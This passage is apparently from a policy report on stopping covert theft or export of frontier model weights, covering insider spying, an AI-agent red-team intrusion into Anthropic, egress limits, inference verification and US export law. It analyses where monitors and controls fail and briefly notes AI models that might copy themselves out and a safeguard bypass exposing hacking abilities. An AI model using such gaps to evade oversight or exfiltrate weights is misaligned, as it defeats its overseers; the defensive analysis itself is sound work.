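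Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Prosecutors say he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for his family, that the Saudi government first paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyer says the officer is a relative by marriage and the wife left because of a visa problem. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) also reports an allegation that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family. A judge set the trial for 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). He has since left custody on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on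 OpenAI released on bond*).

OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The charge concerns conversations, which can reveal research methods and plans even if no file leaves the building. The company's controls worked fairly well, since staff found the device within days and camera footage led to a suspect. They worked partly because the suspect had no legitimate reason to be in the room. An executive who attended a meeting and later passed the same information to a foreign government would have looked normal on camera.

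The second incident became public on 26 October. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists what Cathedral says they reached, including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites researchers to look for weaknesses.

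Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but said that it never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. The spokesperson also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside tools.

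Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security tools, so it gains from an alarming result, while Anthropic gains from a reassuring one. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Washington Post. He thought that Cathedral had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

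If Anthropic's account is right, the barrier between its office systems and its weights held. But researchers who limit what they access cannot show whether a spy who kept going would have reached the weights. The salaries and private messages Cathedral found would also help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe, and the job offers would show it which posts were open.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how a contractor's access let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April, on the day of its limited release. Access to a model through an account does not give anyone its weights, but the case shows how hard it is for a developer to keep track of everyone with access.

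### When leaders approve the exception

Every security system needs exceptions because engineers must repair broken servers, move models to new data centres and recover from failures. Somebody therefore has the power to relax each control, and that person's authority ultimately comes from the company's leadership. Executives who wanted to send weights abroad could approve a new site, recipient or piece of software, and the controls would then permit the transfer without anyone having to break in.

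Even stricter rules may not restrain a company's leaders. The SL5 standard's *Threat Model* takes a wider view of insider threats than most policies do, including AI models that might copy themselves out of the company. It protects "covered models", whose capabilities pass thresholds that the organisation itself designates. Leaders who set those thresholds could also decide that a particular model fell below them, which would exempt it from the strictest controls.

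The main reply to this argument is that executives rarely copy files themselves. They need an engineer who can reach the weights, someone to approve the access and someone to release the keys. If the transfer goes over a network, the people who monitor traffic may also see it. Any of these people can refuse, keep messages about the transfer, or talk about it years later, after they have left for a competitor.

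A simple model gives a sense of how much protection these witnesses offer. If *k* people learn of a transfer and each independently has a chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance of a report is 34 per cent with four witnesses and 72 per cent with twelve. Even the lower figure would alarm a leader planning a transfer.

This reply is weaker than it looks because a witness has to recognise what is happening before reporting it. Developers copy models to new foreign data centres every month. An engineer who makes such a copy probably doesn't know whether the company has told the government about it, while officials know what the company disclosed but not what the engineer did. If only one witness in four realises that something is wrong, the average chance that a given witness makes a report falls to 2.5 per cent,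 and the chance of at least one report from twelve witnesses falls to 26 per cent.

If the transfer took three deliveries, each giving the witnesses a fresh chance to understand what they were seeing, the probability would rise from 26 per cent to about 60 per cent. These figures rest on invented inputs and assume that witnesses act independently, which real witnesses do not. One angry engineer may persuade others to speak, or a manager may frighten a whole team into silence. Legal protection for whistleblowers also affects how many of the people who understand the transfer will risk reporting it.

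The reply is therefore more convincing for a clumsy or repeated transfer than for a single copy that looks like ordinary hosting. To use what employees know, a developer needs a way to report exceptions to its security controls to someone outside the company who can compare them with its disclosures.

### Designs that make an exception visible outside

One approach is to split the key that decrypts the weights. The developer divides it into several shares and sets a minimum number that must come together before anyone can use it. If three of five shares are enough, giving two to outsiders sounds reassuring but achieves nothing, because the company still holds three. In general, if the company holds *c* shares and the minimum is *m*, it needs an outsider's consent only when

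*c* < *m*.

With three shares outside the company and two inside, at least one outsider has to take part. The arrangement also has to cover every usable copy. If the developer kept an unencrypted checkpoint from training, executives could send that one without needing the split key.

An outside key holder would also slow legitimate work, and an outage could stop the developer from serving customers. A less restrictive option is to notify the outsider of transfers without giving them a veto. A transfer can take less than half an hour, so a daily notice would arrive too late to stop it. The outsider would still learn of the transfer while the records were recent.

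Notice is useful only if the company cannot quietly rewrite those records. A developer can chain its log entries together with a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each new fingerprint *h* depends on the new entry *e* and on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Every hour, the company sends the log's latest fingerprint to an outsider. The outsider cannot read the log from the fingerprint, so trade secrets stay private. But if someone later deletes or changes an entry, every fingerprint after that point changes and no longer matches the outsider's copy. The method cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded, so it works best with hardware that releases weights only to approved software, provided this software always writes to the log.

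The developer could also share its list of approved software with an outside auditor. Each time it allowed another program to decrypt the weights, the auditor would receive the program's fingerprint and could ask to see the code. Executives could still add a program that exports weights, but not without the auditor being notified, which would address the main weakness of confidential computing. The auditor would need enough skill to understand the code and enough independence to object.

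Physical limits are harder to relax in secret than software settings. The SL5 standard limits how fast data can leave an enclave and requires encrypted drives for larger transfers between enclaves. Someone moving a large amount of data would then have to carry drives, which guards or couriers might remember. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for data hidden in a model's answers, which is intended to help developers move from SL3 to SL4. If the developer alone runs that check, its leaders can switch it off.

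Choosing the outsider is the hardest part of all these designs. A cloud provider already has technical staff on site and can see large movements of data, but it may not want to report one of its biggest customers. An auditor depends on fees from the company it examines. A government agency has the clearest interest in catching a transfer, but a developer may fear that officials with a share of the key would use it as leverage in another dispute. Google owns the data centres that run many of its models, so for those models the cloud provider would be another part of the same company.

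## Limiting and checking the data that leaves a data centre

A frontier model's weights take up far more space than most secrets, while the model's answers to users are small. A developer can make it slow and risky to send weights out over a network connection by limiting and checking egress, the data that leaves a data centre or network.

### Why size helps the defender

Rinberg and colleagues assume in one calculation that an average message takes up 2 kilobytes, or roughly a page of text. At that size, the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples is as large as a billion messages:

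2 trillion bytes ÷ 2,000 bytes = 1 billion.

A limit on the volume of outgoing data can protect model weights, because part of a model is worth much less than the whole. It would not protect a short secret such as a password, which would fit within the limit.

A server that runs a language model does predictable work. It multiplies matrices and sends out text, so unusual traffic is easier to recognise there than at a company that stores customers' videos, for example.

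The main difficulty is the volume of answers a popular service sends. In the same calculation, the service sends 1 terabyte of text a day, or 500 million messages, so its ordinary answers add up to the size of the 2-terabyte model every two days. The developer cannot block those answers without shutting down its business, but it can give them one narrow route out and restrict all the others. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend letting a message leave only if it matches a request that came in.

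### What Anthropic has published about bandwidth limits

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of the stronger security it introduced with Claude Opus 4. These controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Security software can block unusually heavy traffic, which may be a sign that someone is copying a model. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits until even an intruder with extensive access to its systems would struggle to remove a model undetected.

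Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the company's limits on outgoing data experimental, whereas many of its other new controls followed established practice. To set the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and how, which also helped them detect intruders. The report presents the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

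Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still lists the limits, alongside rules that stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the end of August the company had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. Under default blocking, someone has to approve each destination before any data can go there, so security staff no longer depend on a monitor to recognise suspicious destinations.

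None of these documents says how low the limits are. A thief who knew the limits would know how much data could leave unnoticed, so the secrecy makes sense, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how much protection the limits give. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's next risk report, says Anthropic lists ten controls over weights, including the bandwidth limits. The company redacted caveats to six of them without saying which.

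Anthropic has become more optimistic about isolating its systems completely. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. On 19 October it reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. The prototypes mainly tested how much productivity the company would lose, and staff had not focused on making physical security equally strong.

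### How delay improves the chance of detection

Let *D* be the amount of data that someone wants to move and *r* the amount that can leave each day without attracting attention. The transfer then takes

*T* = *D* ÷ *r*.

If 10 gigabytes a day can leave the data centre unnoticed, transferring the 2-terabyte model would take 200 days, compared with 27 minutes over the unrestricted link described earlier.

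Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model to connect this delay with the risk of discovery. If the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the transfer on each day, the chance that it stays unnoticed until the end is

(1 − *p*)ᵀ.

If the daily chance of detection, *p*, is 1 per cent, a one-day transfer has a 99 per cent chance of staying unnoticed. Over 200 days, that chance falls to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The table shows how strongly the chance of staying unnoticed depends on *p*.

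| Length of transfer | Unnoticed if *p* = 0.1% | Unnoticed if *p* = 1% | Unnoticed if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 30 days | 97% | 74% | 21% |
| 200 days | 82% | 13% | Less than 0.01% |

A bandwidth limit therefore achieves little if there is hardly any monitoring. If the chance of detection is 0.1 per cent a day, more than four in five transfers would finish unnoticed even if they took 200 days.

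Delay also makes the copy less valuable, because open-weight models keep catching up. After a 200-day transfer, the recipient would probably have a model no better than one anybody could download.

The model of detection has two weak assumptions. The first is that each day brings a fresh and equal chance of noticing. In practice, a monitor that misses a transfer on Monday because it does not cover that part of the network will miss it on Tuesday too. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the monitors cover the route at all, and that they then have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day. The chance that a 200-day transfer stays unnoticed is

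0.2 + 0.8 × 0.134 = 0.307,

or about 31 per cent instead of 13. Extending the transfer beyond 200 days could never bring the figure below 20 per cent.

Brown and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no physical access and must use the network. This assumption is reasonable for a foreign hacker but not for a company's own management.

*D* can be smaller than the stored files. Brown and colleagues found that weights can be shrunk enough to shorten transfers considerably. Even halving the data in the example above would cut the transfer to 100 days and raise the chance of staying unnoticed from 13 to 37 per cent. Developers should therefore base their limits on the smallest copy that would still be useful, and plan for less time to respond than they would expect from the file size.

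An incident team's options depend on how long a transfer takes. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish transfers that finish before any human can react, those that take days or weeks, and those that take months or years. The team can help only with the last two. A developer also has to limit the total data leaving its data centres, because thousands of servers that each stay within their own limit could together send a whole model very quickly.

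### Checking answers by running them again

Bandwidth limits cannot be very strict on the route that carries answers to users, and someone who controls the server might try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence called inference verification, in which a trusted machine re-runs a sample of the answers to check that the claimed model produced them normally.

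The check works because a language model's answers are largely repeatable. For each position in an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one using a random-looking number. The software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The same model, request and seed should therefore produce almost the same answer. If a server changes its answers to carry other data, they will contain tokens that do not match the seed.

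The procedure has five steps:

1. The service records each request and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model and code.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random, so that nobody can predict which answers it will check.
3. It runs its own copy of the model over the request and the recorded answer and works out which token the seed should have selected at each position.
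4. It scores each recorded token by how likely an honest run was to produce it.
5. It flags tokens whose scores fall below a threshold, and security staff investigate if too many appear.

In the third step, the server reads the whole recorded text in one pass instead of generating a new answer token by token. This is typically three to ten times faster, and it stops one small difference early in an answer from changing everything after it.

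The fourth step needs a score because even honest runs sometimes disagree. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. That order changes with the number of other requests the server is handling. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 60 per cent and "dog" 40 per cent, and the software picks "cat" whenever a random number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.3, every honest run should produce "cat", so "dog" would get a very low score. If it is 0.59999, a tiny rounding difference could lead an honest run to produce "dog", so "dog" should get a higher score.

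Rinberg and colleagues measured how often such differences occur. They sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95 per cent of the points they mapped had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, 99.8 per cent of points had one continuation. So a developer that closely controls its hardware and software can probably set a stricter threshold.

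The threshold puts a ceiling on how much hidden data can get through. If the check would accept *a*₁ different tokens at the first position, *a*₂ at the second and so on, an answer of *n* tokens can carry at most

log₂ *a*₁ + log₂ *a*₂ + … + log₂ *a*ₙ

bits of hidden data without a flag. Where the check accepts only one token, the position contributes log₂ 1 = 0. The ceiling holds however clever the attacker is, as long as the check itself works as intended.

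### What the tests found

The researchers tested four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B. Each model wrote replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations.

On the largest model, their first scoring method gave the worst possible score to about 0.1 per cent of tokens that the model had chosen correctly. They therefore added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's most likely choices before any randomness was applied. Low-scoring tokens that pass this test are classed as "suspicious" and those that fail it as "dangerous".

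With both tests in place, less than 0.5 per cent of the information capacity of Qwen3-30B's answers remained available for hidden data. An attacker would therefore need more than 200 times as long to send the same amount:

1 ÷ 0.005 = 200.

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for this result below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. The rate is per token, so 1 per cent would produce about five false flags in an honest answer of 500 tokens, while 0.01 per cent would produce about one in every twenty such answers. Even the lower rate would produce a huge number of flags at a large service, so staff would have to add up scores across many answers before acting. The paper leaves each security team to decide how to combine the scores, since nobody knows in advance how an attacker would spread out a transfer.

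Its main worked example also contains a mistake in the units. It describes a 1-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, and says that verification extends a transfer from about one day to more than 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so the transfer would take eight days even without the check. The example works if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day, which matches the 1 terabyte a day that the paper uses elsewhere:

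- 0.5 per cent of 1,000 gigabytes = 5 gigabytes a day.
- 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 5 gigabytes a day = 200 days.

A 2-terabyte model would take 400 days to transfer. If the transfer had a 1 per cent chance of being detected by other means each day, it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of staying unnoticed that long. The 400-day estimate is close to the worst case, because it assumes the attacker controls every answer the service sends. An attacker who controlled a tenth of them would need ten times as long.

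The trusted server does not need to check many answers. If 1 per cent of messages carry hidden data, the chance that a random sample of *n* messages includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

About 460 messages are enough for a 99 per cent chance. If staff want at least 100 such messages before raising an alarm, they need about 12,460, still a tiny share of 500 million messages a day.

These results are promising, but the experiments were easier than real use. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, compared with 2 trillion in this section's example. The prompts came from ordinary users, and an attacker might find others that leave more room for hidden data. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers. Some versions accept more than one possible token, which would weaken the check. Results were slightly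 worse with long prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, has since built a prototype of the idea. In its October update, the company said the prototype was running on its production systems and checking that outputs came from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic, which makes later changes to the data detectable. The signatures have helped it find one rare and harmless fault. The update gives no figures for false alarms or for how much hidden data could get past the prototype, so it shows that a developer can run such a check at scale but not how well the check works at that scale.

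### When the developer is the adversary

Bandwidth limits and inference verification are both designed for a developer that wants to stop the transfer. Leaders who want it to succeed can approve an exception to these controls, as they can to others. If they tell security staff that the traffic is legitimate, *p* falls to zero for everyone who believes them, and the transfer will go unnoticed by those staff however long it takes.

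Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers dishonest leaders. For models that can automate much of AI research, it recommends internal controls on everyone, including the chief executive. But the controls it describes would enforce rules on how staff use models, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendation on its own.

The largest gap in the daily limit on outgoing data is the need to allow approved copies. Under the 10-gigabyte limit, a developer would need 200 days to send a new 2-terabyte model to one other data centre. No company would wait that long to launch a product, so developers must have a faster route for approved copies. A covert copy sent by that route might look like ordinary hosting.

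Using cloud providers makes model weights harder to protect, even when the developer is honest. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the corporate spies Anthropic promised to keep out would include any working for Google, Microsoft and Amazon. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects protection to become harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

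Network controls also miss data that leaves by other means, such as on drives that someone carries out of the building. Backups may already be at another site, where the main data centre's limits do not apply. Rinberg and colleagues' check does not cover physical theft, development systems or backups, and they recommend other defences for these. Completely isolating networks would make physical security even more important. In October Anthropic added physical security at its data centres to its safety goals because it is building more data centres of its own.

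Even for data hidden in answers, the check is only as trustworthy as the people who run it. It depends on complete records, unpredictable sampling, trustworthy seeds and a server that runs the right code, and a developer's leadership can interfere with all of these. The leadership also supplies the reference model and code, so it decides what counts as a normal answer.

Records can be incomplete for a long time by accident. ai.rud.is describes a setting at Anthropic that turned off filters against biological misuse for contractors who rated the model's answers. It also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. This lasted about eleven months and affected roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found no worrying misuse. A company that wanted a gap in its records could presumably create one that was harder to find.

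The check therefore works against the developer only if an outside party runs the trusted server. That party would have to control the server's software, choose the sample and receive the results directly. It would also have to measure independently how much data leaves the building. If the records account for 1,000 gigabytes of answers in a day and the network sent 1,010, the developer would have to explain the other 10.

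The outsider's server needs a copy of the weights to re-run answers, and that copy must also be protected. The server could stay inside the developer's data centre and send out only its verdicts. At one byte each, the verdicts on 12,460 messages would total about 12 kilobytes, so the server could operate under an extremely low bandwidth limit.

This arrangement would make it much harder for the developer's leaders to covertly transfer weights by hiding them in the model's ordinary answers. They would have to send drives or use a route approved for copying weights, and either would probably involve more people and leave more records. But an outsider who checked every answer but never saw the list of approved destinations could still miss a whole model being sent to a new data centre in half an hour.

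## US legal powers over the export of model weights

A developer chooses which data centres may receive its weights, but it may also need the government's permission to send a copy abroad. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine when it does. They cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. BIS wrote a control specifically for model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. Between those dates, the department restricted two models by name in a letter to one company.

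### When moving weights counts as an export

The EAR apply to movements across borders and to some that happen inside one country.

| Term in the EAR | What happens | Example with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Someone sends or carries an item out of the United States | An engineer copies a model from Virginia to Stockholm |
| Re-export | The item goes from one foreign country to another | The Stockholm copy goes on to Abu Dhabi |
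| In-country transfer | The item gets a new user or use within one foreign country | A data centre in Abu Dhabi gives its copy to the host government |
| Deemed export | Someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States | A researcher on a work visa in San Francisco gets access to the files |

A developer that copies a model to its own subsidiary's servers abroad has exported it, even if it receives no payment. Handing over the key to encrypted files is treated the same as handing over the files.

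Many exports need no licence. Whether one is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS gives sensitive items a classification code and states which destinations require a licence. An item without its own code usually needs no licence unless it is destined for an embargoed country, a party on a government blacklist or a forbidden use.

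*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS has long treated sending code abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export. BIS has traditionally not counted it as an export when a company hosts software on an American server and lets foreigners use it without downloading any code. Under this approach, sending Claude's weights to a data centre in Paris is an export, but letting a user in Paris send Claude a question is not.

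Published model weights are not subject to the EAR, which exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, for example by downloading it from a public website. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign buyer but not to publish them. Requiring a licence for published weights would not keep them from a foreign government that can download them. The exclusion does not cover a covert sale, because weights sent to one buyer under a promise of secrecy are not public.

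### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the first classification for model weights, 4E091. According to the law firm King & Spalding, 4E091 covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Models with public weights were exempt.

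The size of that threshold is easier to grasp in chips and days. Suppose that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second:

- 10,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

With 100,000 chips, the same training would take 29 days. The rule was therefore aimed at companies with very large computing clusters.

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. The architecture and supporting code are often public, and where they are not, reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. BIS also thought every copy abroad raised the risk of theft, even one held by an approved company in an allied country with good export controls. But it accepted that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

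The rule therefore required a licence for every destination, with some exceptions. Officials would have judged applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the model's performance and the security that the recipient promised. The exception for companies based in approved countries required compliance with three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centres. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to comply with them, eight months longer than for most of the rule.

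Under two less prominent provisions, the AI Diffusion Rule would still have applied if a developer had trained its model abroad or altered the weights before sending them on. *AGORA's AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that the control covered weights produced outside the United States, for example in Abu Dhabi, in data centres that used controlled American chips. It also covered modified versions, including those trained further or compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits.

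The other provision applied to cloud companies that rented out computing power to train a covered model for a customer based outside the approved countries. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the trained model. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A company that did neither risked liability for helping with an illegal export. The provision would have given someone outside the developer a legal reason to ask where a new model was going.

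### What remains in December 2026

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the text was still in the regulations more than a year later. BIS rescinded the rule through a new regulation on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this also removed the classification for model weights.

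As of December 2026, no standing US export control specifically covers closed model weights. The general rules for items without their own classification code still apply to weights if they count as software or technology under the Export Administration Regulations. No court has decided whether they do.

If the EAR cover weights, the legality of a secret transfer depends largely on who receives it. A developer would need a licence to send its model to Iran, to a blacklisted Chinese company or to someone it knows to be working for Chinese military intelligence. It probably would not need one to send the same files to a private buyer in Britain. Hiding that sale from the government might deceive investors or break a contract, but secrecy alone would not make the export illegal.

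The end of the rule also makes it less certain that American law covers weights created abroad, because BIS has removed the provision that settled the question. The EAR apply to items in the United States, to American items elsewhere and to some foreign products made with American technology. These categories less clearly cover a model that an American company trains entirely in a foreign data centre than one it trains in Virginia.

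The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a single company to get a licence for particular exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter. This is faster than issuing a rule, because the letter binds the company on receipt and BIS does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. Anthropic received such a letter in June.

### The letters to Anthropic

The letter of 12 June, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and counted access by a foreign national anywhere in the world as such a transfer. *Mayer Brown's Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Researchers had apparently used it to access the models' full ability to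 find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and said it contained no details of the security concern. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company complied by shutting off both models worldwide. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

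On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter exempting Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners", including the partners' own foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, the version with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, so the public model stayed offline longer than the more dangerous one. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government wanted defenders to find flaws in their own networks before anyone else did.

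A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models 18 days after the episode began. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as also covering deemed exports, so foreign staff no longer needed permission. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks and deal with them.

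### The legal grounds and the objections to them

Commerce relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown doubts that the emerging-technology provision fits an AI model. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. BIS could answer that weights are information necessary to use the software that runs the model. That argument is plausible for the weight files but weaker for a customer who only sends the model questions and reads its answers.

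The military-intelligence provision has a different weakness. It lists particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented. The government might reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from any country. If that justified a worldwide requirement, BIS could use the provision to restrict almost any online service worldwide, and the list of countries would limit very little.

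The letter also treated access through an API as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the opposite view of cloud software, and the opinions are still on its website. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks it now. This inference is fairly weak, since legislators sometimes propose a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

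These objections would help a covert seller much less than they would have helped Anthropic. Sending files out of the country is an ordinary export, so the government would not need a new theory of remote access to treat it as one. A letter forbidding a developer to send a named model to Chinese intelligence would avoid most of the problems Mayer Brown describes. The main remaining question would be whether weights count as technology.

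Legion LegalTech, a San Jose legal software company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to set the order aside. The company had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company accused the government of exceeding its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers statute.

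Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Spencer Fane's Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on either legal ground, so Commerce can send the same kind of letter again, and the next recipient will have no precedent to rely on.

### Emergency economic powers

The emergency powers that Redwood describes come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use them, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could then normally block the sale of a model to a foreign buyer, because the buyer would acquire an interest in the files.

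Such an order could close several gaps in the export rules. It would not depend on a classification code or a count of training operations, and it could cover payments and services as well as the files. The president could also apply it to banks and cloud companies that helped. If the buyer is already on the Treasury's sanctions list, dealing with that buyer is illegal without a new order.

For other buyers, the president can make a sale a crime only by issuing an order before the transfer. If he learns of the sale afterwards, he can still freeze the buyer's American assets and forbid further deliveries. The Act is therefore most useful when the government already suspects that a transfer is planned.

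A developer might also argue that model weights fall under the Act's exemption for "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. Congress wrote the exemption to stop presidents from using emergency powers to restrict the exchange of ideas. In 2020, judges cited it when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The argument seems weak for a secret sale of software that can break into computer networks, but no court has considered it.

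### Penalties and who would face them

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who willfully violates the export rules can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million for each violation. The emergency powers statute has the same maximum penalties. Both statutes also cover people who conspire in a violation or help with it, so an executive who orders an illegal transfer is responsible even if someone else copies the weights.

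Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused knew the conduct was illegal. An engineer who thought the destination was an ordinary data centre would probably not be guilty of a crime. While no published control covers weights, executives might also defend themselves with a lawyer's memo advising that no licence was necessary. A prior letter from BIS would make that defence much harder.

Other laws are a poor substitute for export controls. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is a serious federal crime, but only if someone takes the secrets without authority. If the company itself approved the transfer, prosecutors would struggle to show that anything was stolen. They would have a better case against a chief executive who sold the weights and kept the money, because the shareholders would be victims. Anyone who lied to federal investigators about a transfer would commit a separate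 crime, even if the transfer itself was legal.

The company also faces civil penalties, which the government can impose without proving a guilty state of mind. The maximum is usually twice the value of the transaction. BIS imposed that maximum on the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials in February 2026, in a settlement of about $252 million. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, a penalty the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists alongside prison and fines in its account of a BIS warning about Chinese chips.

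A fine of twice the price sounds severe, but it deters a seller only if discovery is likely. Let *P* be the price and *p* the chance that the authorities find out. The expected fine exceeds the income from the sale only when

*p* × 2*P* > *P*, or *p* > 1/2.

If the government fines the seller twice the sale price and also takes back the proceeds, the seller loses three times the price on discovery. These penalties deter a sale when the chance of discovery is above one third, whatever the price. If a copy goes to an affiliate without payment, there may be no transaction value to double, and the maximum fine then falls to a few hundred thousand dollars per violation. Prison and the collapse of the company's value are probably stronger deterrents.

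### The November rule on remote access to chips

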